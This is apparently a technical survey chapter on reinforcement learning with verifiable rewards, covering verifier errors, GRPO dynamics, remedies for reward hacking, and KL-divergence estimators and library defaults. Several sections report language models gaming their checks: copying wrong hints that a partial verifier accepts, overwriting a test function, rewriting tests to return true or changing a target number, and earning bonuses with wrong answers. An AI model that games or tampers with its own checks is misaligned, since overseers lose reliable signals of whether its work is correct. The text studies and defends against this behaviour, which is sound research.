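In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained Qwen2-0.5B with GRPO against a verifier that checks only part of each answer. Over 20 rounds, the share of test responses that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These are averages over five seeds, and both trends appeared in all five.

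The task is a substitution puzzle. The prompt gives a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, e.g. 1 with 21 and 2 with 12, and six digits to replace. A correct answer has all 12 resulting digits right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right two digits and has at least one error before them, so copying the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer. Before RL, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit, so it could already produce all three.

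The verifier accepts every correct answer, so the policy could have earned the same reward by solving the puzzle. A simple model helps to explain why it didn't. Suppose the policy chooses between a correct answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ and a separate logit for each. The gradient of the acceptance rate $p_G + p_H$ is $p_G\,p_N$ on the first logit and $p_H\,p_N$ on the second, so under gradient ascent

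$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p_N\,(p_H - p_G).$$

Correct responses and errors that the verifier accepts earn the same reward, but whichever is more common gains on the other. At the start, 39.1% of test responses were accepted errors and 30.5% were correct, so the errors had the advantage.

The simple model gets the direction right but underestimates the size of the effect. It predicts that errors would make up roughly 70% of accepted answers once acceptance reached 99.4%, whereas the actual share was 97.8%. In a real network, all responses share the same weights. Moya and colleagues prove that in this general case the share of errors among accepted answers, $q$, grows exactly when

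$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)^\top(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G\rVert^2 > 0,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of each kind of response. The second term is the head start, which is never negative. The first, which they call leakage, is positive when an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. With separate logits, the two terms are −1 and $2q$, so errors spread only if they make up more than half of accepted answers. Copying a hint is the same skill on every prompt, so reinforcing it on one prompt probably strengthens it on the others, which would make the leakage less negative or even positive.

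In simulations with a much simpler policy, the change in accuracy depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, accuracy kept rising. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### Auditing accepted answers

Logging more curves would not have exposed this failure. The training computation never uses correctness, so the rewards, gradients, KL and entropy would have been identical if every accepted answer had been right. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no monitor limited to the training record can distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, a KL penalty cannot guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct answers.

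The proof does not apply to someone who reads the responses and knows the right answers, because that person adds information about correctness. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit. In practice, an audit can be done by a person who checks a sample of responses or by a stricter program, such as a larger set of unit tests. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 accepted answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong answer.

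Audits can also guide training. Moya and colleagues used the audited answers to estimate which change in the weights would make accepted errors more likely, and added a step in the opposite direction to each update. In a second version, they first removed the part of this step that would change the acceptance rate.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
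| GRPO | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with simple correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with simple correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| GRPO with adjusted correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with adjusted correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

At a quarter, the adjusted version needed only 72 audits per run. It reached high accuracy sooner than the simple version but ended no higher, so the simple version is the better one to try first. These audits were always right, and every accepted answer was equally likely to be audited. If a human auditor missed subtle errors, the policy could still learn to make them.

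### Overwriting the tests

In coding tasks, the policy may be able to change the check itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) introduced an open coding environment in which Qwen3-4B learns to do this. The prompts are medium and hard LeetCode problems, and each mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model's code defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the environment's version. The prompt does not mention that this is possible.

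In the first published runs, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. With GRPO and 16 rollouts per prompt, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its responses to evaluation problems passed only the model's own tests. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the test function, so counting only wrong answers as hacks would have missed them. Models trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time.

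The same runs compared three remedies, usually with three seeds each. The first penalizes rollouts that a detector flags as hacks, and the second filters them out of the update. The third, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the hack is allowed, in the hope that it will not hack when the instruction is absent.

| Remedy | Detector | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Exact | About 0% |
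| Filtering | Exact | 0.9%, after a slow rise during training |
| Penalty | Exact, with 10% of its labels made wrong | 15% on average, because one run hacked heavily |
| Penalty | Probe on the model's activations, 80% accurate | 0% |
| Penalty | LLM judge, about 50% accurate | Mostly prevented, but coding accuracy suffered |
| Filtering | The same LLM judge | Two of three runs hacked |
| Inoculation prompting | None | From low to almost complete, depending on the run |

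The way GRPO computes advantages explains much of the difference between penalties and filtering. Take a group of eight rollouts with two correct solutions, two hacks and four failures. With neither penalties nor filtering, the hacks and the correct solutions all get an advantage of +1. Filtering removes the hacks before computing the advantages, so the correct solutions get +1.41, but nothing makes the hacks less likely. If the hacks stay in the group with a reward of 0, they each get −0.58. Filtering also keeps rewarding correct solutions that replace the test function, which may be why hacking slowly increased even with an exact detector.

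A penalty can work with an imperfect detector if most hacks get flagged. Suppose the reward is 0 for a flagged hack and 1 for a missed one, and the detector misses 10% of hacks. The average reward for a hack is then 0.1. If the group's average reward is 0.3, hacking becomes less likely. On a problem where the group's average is 0.02, the same hack gets five times the average reward and becomes more likely. The LLM judge fits this pattern because it flagged 85% to 95% of the hacks, though it also flagged many legitimate rollouts, which hurt learning.

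The arithmetic also suggests that easier problems should help, because a higher average reward reduces the advantage of a hack with a given detection rate. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up presented at an ICML workshop, found that including easier problems can reduce hacking. Better detectors cut hacking from 70–100%, depending on the seed, to 0% in two other environments. One was a medical chat from the earlier work, in which flattery earns reward, and the other was a biography task added in the follow-up, in which invented facts earn reward. Training against a detector can favour hacks that it fails to detect, so the final hacking rate needs an independent check.

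### When hacking takes over

The hack is easy to recognize in these coding tasks, so researchers can tell when it spread in many runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 GRPO runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. All but 20 used the test-overwriting loophole. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and the reward accepted code that passed only those, so the policy could write the expected outputs directly into its code.

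Onset here means the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. This definition is simpler than the two-signal onset used for judges with a planted bias, and it marks a later point, when hacking has already been spreading for some time.

The hacking rate before RL was a poor predictor of onset. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. The initial rate affects how soon the policy samples a hack, but it is little help in predicting how much reinforcing that hack on one prompt will increase hacking on others.

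Two training choices affected the onset:

- **Rollouts per prompt.** Deng and colleagues tried 16 to 64 and found that larger groups can bring the onset forward. If a hack has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any rollout, a group of 16 contains at least one 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 does so 6.2% of the time. A lone hack among failures also gets a larger advantage in a larger group, just as a lone correct answer does.
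- **Prompt order.** Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with hacks. The result is compatible with that of Wong and colleagues, because a run that uses up its easy problems first has none left to raise the average reward later.

Repeated runs of the same recipe also had quite different onsets, so a single run is weak evidence that one recipe is safer than another.

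Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset without running the full training. For every prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other outcome. At each step it samples rollouts from these probabilities, computes GRPO-like advantages, and updates the probabilities for all prompts using coefficients fitted to earlier runs. They fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6B model and tested it on eight new recipes for the 4B model, with ten real runs of each recipe.

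| Prediction method | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator can beat real runs because it can average over 100 simulated runs, which removes much of the random variation from its estimate. The 23.5% mostly measures this variation, since it is the typical gap between the median of five runs and the median of the other five. The simulator's main limitation is that the new recipe must use the same pool of prompts as the runs the simulator was fitted to.

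Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher. This nearly doubles the usable steps for someone who cannot close a loophole, but the run still needs a stopping rule because the loophole remains.

### Models that rarely find the hack

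Other attempts to produce hacking have had less success. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Across many variations of RL, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed, which are verifier errors but don't show that the policy learned an exploit.

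The number of exploits may explain the contrast with the test-overwriting runs. In those runs, the same trick works on every problem, so each success makes the policy more likely to use it on all of them. With 26 exploits, each works on only about 29 problems on average, and the policy has to find them separately. EleutherAI also found little transfer between exploits in Qwen models. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3 32B used the other 13 unprompted less than 5% of the time, compared with about 25% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B.

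A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B also shows that reward hacking depends heavily on whether the policy ever samples the hack. The task was arithmetic, and the checker had a planted bug that made it also accept the result of ignoring every minus sign. The model never found this by itself. When the sums were longer and the prompt included the wrong value as a hint and an example of copying it, accuracy fell from 64% to 0 in about five steps.

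The experiment also tested a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The probe separated hacked from honest responses almost perfectly, but so did comparing the answer with the hint. Before the model began to write, the probe performed close to chance, so it wasn't useful as an early warning. This was a single run with an obvious hack. In the Qwen3-4B runs, a probe worked well as the detector for a penalty. When a hack is visible in the text, a string match takes less compute and is easier to check, so it makes sense to try that first.

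### Hacks learned from fine-tuning data

A policy may also start RL with a hack it learned during supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which they kept out of training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem.

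Of eight instruction-tuned models trained with GRPO and no further fine-tuning, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. In the next experiment, the models were first fine-tuned on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. Of the 16,000 solutions collected, the 15,599 that passed the test were kept, including about 190 (1.2%) that had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still hacked close to 0% of the time, but under GRPO the rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

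This comparison alone can't separate the effect of the cheating examples from that of fine-tuning in general. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout RL. They also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. With 5%, three small models began to hack later than with 10% or 20%. The final hacking rate for Qwen2.5-3B was about 19% with 5% cheating examples and around 50% with the higher shares, while Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% in every case.

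The examples also seem to have taught a particular way of cheating. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by rewriting the test to return "true". Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, never edited the test and changed the target number instead. A text search for the rewritten test would have missed the changed number, but comparing both files with their originals would catch either change.

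Khalifa and colleagues then tried several remedies on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. All of them reduced hacking to below 20%, but their effects on real performance differed.

| Remedy | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples before fine-tuning | Reached about 0.78, the highest |
| Subtract 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward for a detected hack | Recovered and kept improving |
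| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Prompt that forbids changing the tests, mild wording | Settled near 0.40 |
| The same, strict wording | Fell to zero |

The strict prompt illustrates why a low hacking rate is not enough, since a policy that never cheats but also solves no problems has a hacking rate of zero.

The partial penalties worked even though a detected hack still earned more than a failure. In a group with only hacks and failures, GRPO's rescaling gives the hacks the same positive advantage whether they earn 0.25 or 1. The penalty can discourage hacking only in groups that also contain enough correct answers. On a harder task with few correct answers, giving detected hacks a reward of zero or less would be safer.

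Filtering the fine-tuning data requires checking only once that the solutions are really correct, so it is the natural first step for anyone training on another model's solutions. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the verifier in a read-only file during RL. This stops the policy from rewriting the verifier but not from changing the numbers or the target in the problem file, so they also recommend checking the files for tampering.

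### Bonuses for wrong answers

A composite reward can also go wrong when every part of it works as intended. It combines a score for a correct answer with bonuses or penalties for behaviour, such as using evidence or keeping to a format. If the policy can earn the bonuses without being correct, it may improve its behaviour score in ways that make its answers less accurate.

Verma's 4-billion-parameter search agent answers questions by querying a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In its first composite version, the reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

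$$R = F_1 + w_g\,(\text{grounding}) - w_c\,(\text{cost}) - w_r\,(\text{redundancy}) - w_a\,(\text{invalid actions}).$$

$F_1$ measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. The three penalties are for making many searches, repeating similar ones and writing malformed tool calls.

| Step | Training reward | Exact match on held-out questions | Other changes |
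|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapses | Poor | Responses become very long and hit the cap |
| 1,416 | Collapses again | Poor | Verma had doubled the cap |

Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but his table shows the divergence by step 1,000. The run visibly broke down at step 1,302, at least 300 steps later. Anyone who waited for the training reward to fall would have missed the whole period in which the agent was getting worse.

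The drop in exact match is less certain than it looks. At that stage, Verma selected checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset. If these averages cover six such datasets, the 6.9-point drop has a standard error of about 4 points. The later collapse makes the diagnosis more plausible, but this was one run.

The summed reward can rise while answers get worse. Suppose grounding has a weight of 0.3 and the penalties do not change. An agent with an average $F_1$ of 0.35 and grounding of 50% earns 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. If $F_1$ falls to 0.28 and grounding rises to 88%, it earns 0.28 + 0.26 = 0.54.

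GRPO makes the problem worse on hard questions. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in the behaviour terms, and GRPO's rescaling turns a slight difference in grounding into a large advantage. The same happens with a judge that adds a small bonus for a certain phrase. Lowering $w_g$ doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Verma also concludes that retuning the weights would only move the problem, and that the form of the reward has to change.

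### The correctness gate

His solution multiplies the behaviour terms by a number that depends on how correct the answer is:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B,$$

where $B$ is the weighted sum of the bonus and penalties above, and $\sigma$ is the same function that turns a score gap into a probability in a reward model. The multiplier $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an $F_1$ of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In the group of eight wrong answers, all rewards are now 0 if none has any overlap with the reference, so the policy learns nothing from grounding alone.

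Verma argues that the gate should be smooth because this "keeps the reward differentiable". That is no reason to prefer it, since policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward. For a prompt with possible responses $y$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The weights $\theta$ affect how likely each response is, but not the reward for a given response, so $R(y)$ enters the gradient only as a number. The same holds for GRPO, which computes the advantages from the rewards and then treats them as constants. In the substitution puzzle, the reward was either 0 or 1, and the policy learned from it without difficulty.

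A better argument for a graded gate is that it gives a half-right answer a higher reward if the answer used the retrieved evidence. If the bonus required an exact match, half-right answers would earn the same reward whether or not they used the evidence. The choice of function matters little, though. Verma's function gives a half-right answer 43% of the bonus for a perfect one, and multiplying by $F_1$ would give it 50%.

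The gate also weakens the penalties. A completely wrong answer after 20 repeated searches now earns 0, the same as a wrong answer after one search. If excessive searching is a concern, gating only the bonus may be better, although small penalties could then dominate groups of wrong answers, as grounding did before. A hard limit on the number of searches avoids that problem.

The evidence for the gate is encouraging but limited. In Verma's comparisons, a run without the gate did not collapse but performed worse or declined, which suggests that the gate improves the answers more than it prevents collapse. In a run with $F_1$ alone, the agent searched excessively and training collapsed, so removing the behaviour terms did not solve the problem. The best gated agent averaged 30.8% in one of his two larger evaluations and about 23.1% in the other, both with 500 questions per dataset. He considers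 its rank among his own agents reliable, but not its absolute score.

The gate also works only if the policy gets some answers right. If $F_1$ is near zero on almost every rollout, the gate removes nearly all of the behaviour terms and leaves the policy with little to learn from. For such tasks, Verma recommends supervised fine-tuning, partial credit or easier questions before adding the gate.

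## What a logged KL value measures

A curve labelled "KL" can show any of three comparisons. A value that is alarming for one may be normal for another.

| Comparison | At the start of the run | Later in the run | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and reference policy (KL to reference) | 0 | Accumulates from batch to batch | The policy has drifted far from its starting model |
| Policy and the policy that sampled the batch | 0 | Returns to 0 with each new batch | The latest updates were large |
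| Trainer and sampler, with the same weights | Slightly above 0 | Should stay small | The two engines compute different probabilities |

The last comparison exists because many runs generate text with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients in separate training code. *GRPO Trainer*, a page in Hugging Face's TRL documentation, attributes the difference in token probabilities between the two to numerical precision and hardware-specific optimizations.

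Papers mix up these names too. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots "PPO-KL" as drift from the reference policy, although PPO codebases commonly use such a label for the change since sampling. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives its GRPO baseline a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, the same value as in *DeepSeekMath*, but measures the KL from the policy that sampled the batch. Those experiments trained models from scratch, so there was no starting model worth staying close to. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when rewards were sparse. This is evidence for limiting the size of updates, but not for penalizing drift from a reference policy.

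### Nats per token and nats per response

Suppose responses average 500 tokens and each token contributes 0.02 nats of KL. A codebase that averages over tokens logs 0.02, and one that sums over each response logs 10, so the same run can produce KL curves that differ by a factor of 500. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) averages over tokens, while Gao and colleagues reported nats per response. The peak at 7.4 nats in the worked overoptimization curve would be 0.015 nats per token for 500-token responses.

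Converting between nats per token and nats per response requires knowing how the codebase averages. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.1 nats each and another has 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each, so both have a KL of 10 nats. Averaging within each response first gives 0.055 nats per token, while pooling all 1,100 tokens gives 0.018. Multiplying the pooled figure by the average length of 550 tokens gives the correct 10 nats per response, but doing the same with the first figure gives about 30.

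Changes in response length can also make the two curves move differently. If responses double in length while KL per token stays constant, KL per response doubles.

### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

The exact KL to reference is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Codebases estimate it from the tokens the policy happened to sample, usually with one of three formulas from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a sampled token $a_t$,

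$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

Here $r$ is a probability ratio, not a reward. Consider a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C.

| Token | Policy | Reference | $r$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
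| B | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | −2.30 | 2.65 | 6.70 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.60 | 3.33 | −1.20 | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The exact KL is 0.85 nats. On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ give this value and $k_2$ gives a slightly different one.

A single $k_1$ is negative whenever the policy samples a token that it considers less likely than the reference policy does. The expected value of $k_1$ over the policy's samples cannot be negative, because $k_1 = -\log r$ is at least $1 - r$, and the expected value of $r$ is 1. (Weighting each $r$ by the policy's probability gives the reference probabilities, which sum to 1.) The average over a small batch can still fall below zero by chance, but if it stays there over many tokens, the likely cause is a bug.

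$k_3$ relies on the same inequality. It adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$, which leaves the average unchanged but makes every value zero or positive. It also removes most of the noise when the two policies are close. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.50 each and the reference gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the KL is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.10 for $k_1$ and 0.0003 for $k_3$, so $k_1$ would need about 40,000 tokens to estimate the KL to within 10%.

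However, a single token can cause a spike in the average $k_3$. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy has lowered it to 0.0001, then $r$ is 2,000 and $k_3$ is about 1,991. Sampling that token once in a batch of 100,000 adds 0.02 to the average, as much as the whole KL in the 500-token example. Logging the largest $k_3$ in the batch along with the average makes such spikes easy to recognize.

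Another way to reduce the noise is to use more of the probabilities the model has already computed. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes an estimator that does this. Some libraries can sum over the whole vocabulary at each position, which removes the noise from sampling the token there but takes more memory.

All three formulas assume the tokens came from the policy in the denominator of $r$. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that for other tokens, the average of $k_3$ no longer estimates the KL in either direction. That average is still non-negative, so it can hide a mistake that would show up in $k_1$.

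Papers also define the ratio in opposite ways. Yao and colleagues put the policy on top and adjust the formulas, so their estimators are the same as those above. *SeRL* (2025) also puts the policy on top but prints the formulas as if the reference were on top. For token A, those printed formulas would give a $k_1$ of −1.39 instead of 1.39 and a $k_3$ of 1.61 instead of 0.64. It helps to work out token A by hand before comparing a formula with your code.

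### From a value to a gradient

A good estimate of the KL doesn't necessarily make a good penalty, since a penalty works through its gradient. Let $K$ be the estimator summed over a response $y$. The gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[K] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta K\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first part of the gradient comes from changes in the estimate for responses already sampled, and the second from changes in which responses the policy samples. If the estimator is a term in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first part. If it is part of the reward, the optimizer treats it as a fixed number, leaving only the second part. Each placement therefore omits one part of the gradient, which is harmless only if that part is zero.

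For $k_1$, the first part is zero when training is on-policy, i.e. when the policy being updated is the one that sampled the batch. The gradient of $k_1$ for one token is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, known in statistics as the score, and its average is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

So $k_1$ in the loss adds noise but has no average effect, whatever its coefficient. In the reward, $k_1$ gives the correct gradient.

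With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient for one token is $(1 - r)$ times the score. With $k_2$, it is $-\log r$ times the score, which is correct for a single token choice but ignores how that choice affects the KL of later tokens.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference | $r$ | Weight with $k_2$ in the loss | Weight with $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
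| 4 times higher (token A) | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times lower (token B) | 10 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 1,000 times lower | 1,000 | −6.91 | −999 |

A positive weight lowers the token's probability and a negative weight raises it. With $k_3$, the weight levels off at 1 however far the policy has raised a token's probability. Multiplied by the *DeepSeekMath* coefficient of 0.04, it is at most 0.04, while advantages are around 1. If a judge keeps rewarding a stock phrase, this penalty is too weak to keep the phrase's probability low.

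For tokens that the policy has made less likely, the pull grows without bound. With the same coefficient, a token made 1,000 times less likely gets a weight of about −40 when it is sampled. Such tokens are sampled rarely enough that the average pull stays moderate, but a single one can cause a spike in the gradient norm.

Putting $k_3$ in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. In the three-token example, token A's penalty is 0.64, below the average of 0.85, while the penalties for B and C are above average. The penalty therefore raises the probability of A, which is already too likely, and lowers the probabilities of B and C, which are already too unlikely. With $k_1$, A's penalty is above average, and the penalty moves all three probabilities back towards the reference.

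### A Comedy of Estimators

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared these placements in training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The algorithm was RLOO, which uses the average reward of a prompt's other rollouts as the baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation.

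| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable for Llama at every coefficient except 0.1, and for Qwen at some |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Partly points away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Correct for a different divergence, the KL from the reference to the policy at each token | Stable, but less accurate than $k_1$ in the reward |

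The instability with $k_1$ in the loss must come from noise, since the term has no average effect on-policy. The paper lists Qwen at 0.1 as both stable and unstable.

After 250 steps, Shah and colleagues tested the stable settings on two maths benchmarks and on college physics, chemistry and biology. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored 6.2% higher on maths and 19.1% higher on science with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss. Llama gained 15.9% on maths and 3.7% on science. These gains are relative, so 6.2% on a score of 50 is about 3 points.

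It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the correct gradient, because the same coefficient gives a different penalty strength in each placement. In the reward, each token is penalized for its own $k_1$ and that of every later token. At 10 nats per response and a coefficient of 0.05, the first token's penalty is 0.5 on average, while $k_3$ in the loss pulls a raised token down by at most 0.05. Smaller coefficients gave better scores with both placements, so the ranking may partly reflect how tightly each penalty constrained the policy. A comparison at equal KL to reference would help separate the two effects.

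A follow-up on Qwen2.5-7B gives better evidence for the gradient explanation. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. With a coefficient of 0.1, using $k_3$ in both places beat using it in the loss alone after 150 steps and did best on the science questions. Using $k_1$ in both places also beat using $k_3$ in the loss.

Shah and colleagues repeated the comparison with asynchronous training, in which the sampling policy lags behind the one being updated. They used Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game with lags of 5, 10 and 20 and a coefficient of 0.005. None of the four placements gives an exact gradient in this setting, but $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss kept training stable, while runs without a penalty were unstable. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on maths with a lag of 10.

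In on-policy training, Qwen3-4B learned to predict the inputs and outputs of programs best with no KL penalty, so the penalty did not always help.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found a similar failure in diffusion language models. With $k_1$ in the loss, the logged KL fell far below zero and the gradient norm grew out of control, whereas both stayed stable with $k_2$. A falling KL curve is not always a good sign, because when the samples no longer come from the current policy, the optimizer can lower $k_1$ by making those samples less likely.

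### Why KL in the reward can fail with GRPO

The main disagreement in 2026 comes from Yao and colleagues, who put the KL in the reward before GRPO's normalization and saw training collapse on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can explain much of the difference from the RLOO runs. Suppose four correct answers have KLs of 8, 10, 10 and 12 nats. With a coefficient of 0.01, their rewards become 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88, and GRPO converts these to advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. As with the search agent's grounding bonus, lowering the coefficient would not change these advantages. Yao and colleagues sampled five rollouts per prompt, so if a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all five are correct in 59% of groups, and in those groups the policy learns only from differences in KL.

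Their solution, FRPO, computes the usual GRPO advantage from the verifier's rewards and only then subtracts the KL penalty:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t}^{\text{FRPO}} = \hat{A}_i - \beta \sum_{j \ge t} k_1(i,j).$$

Here $k_1(i,j)$ is the value of $k_1$ for token $j$ of rollout $i$. A penalty in the loss leaves out the sum over later tokens. If an early token leads to a passage that is unlikely under the reference policy, this formula penalizes the early token for it.

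The table averages their results on six maths benchmarks. Each score is the share of problems that at least one of 16 samples solved.

| Qwen3 base model | Before RL | GRPO, no KL | GRPO, KL in loss | GRPO, KL in reward | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.9% | Collapsed | 52.2% |
| 4B | 47.5% | 59.1% | 68.3% | Collapsed | 66.6% |
| 30B | 55.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% | Collapsed | 72.6% |

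FRPO clearly helped only the 30B model, which is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The 4B model did better with the ordinary penalty in the loss. The standard deviations in the paper come from resampling answers, so they don't measure how much repeated training runs would differ.

One of their ablations also complicates the case against $k_3$. On the 1.7B model, FRPO with $k_3$ in place of $k_1$ averaged 52.4%, even though this setup is close to putting $k_3$ in the reward. FRPO's coefficient of 0.01 may have been too small to cause a collapse, but Shah and colleagues saw instability even at 0.005 in their asynchronous runs.

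The best estimator also depends on what it is used for. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) used the estimators to choose which tokens to clip rather than to penalize the policy, and found that $k_3$ worked best on Qwen3-1.7B.

### Library defaults

Many GRPO runs now have no KL penalty unless the user turns it on.

| Library | Default | If you turn the penalty on |
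|---|---|---|
| TRL (GRPO) | Coefficient 0, so no penalty | $k_3$ in the loss |
| Unsloth (GRPO) | Coefficient 0, and no reference model in memory | A higher coefficient keeps the policy closer to the reference |
| verl | No KL term in the loss | `use_kl_loss=True` adds one with a coefficient of 0.001 |
| OpenRLHF | No KL term in the loss unless the run sets `use_kl_loss` | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` unset, puts $k_1$ in the reward |

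The Unsloth entry comes from its *Advanced RL Documentation*, and the OpenRLHF settings are those Shah and colleagues recommend. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* instructs users to switch the KL loss on, so a run that keeps verl's default differs from the published algorithm. Hugging Face justifies TRL's default by citing several studies in which GRPO worked without the KL penalty. Its *TRL documentation* sets the KL coefficient to 0.001 for a recipe modelled on DeepSeek-R1.

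TRL logs the KL to the reference model only when the KL coefficient is nonzero, so a default run doesn't record drift. Setting a negligible coefficient such as $10^{-6}$ enables the logging but requires keeping the reference model in memory. The alternative is to save checkpoints and compute the KL afterwards on freshly sampled responses.

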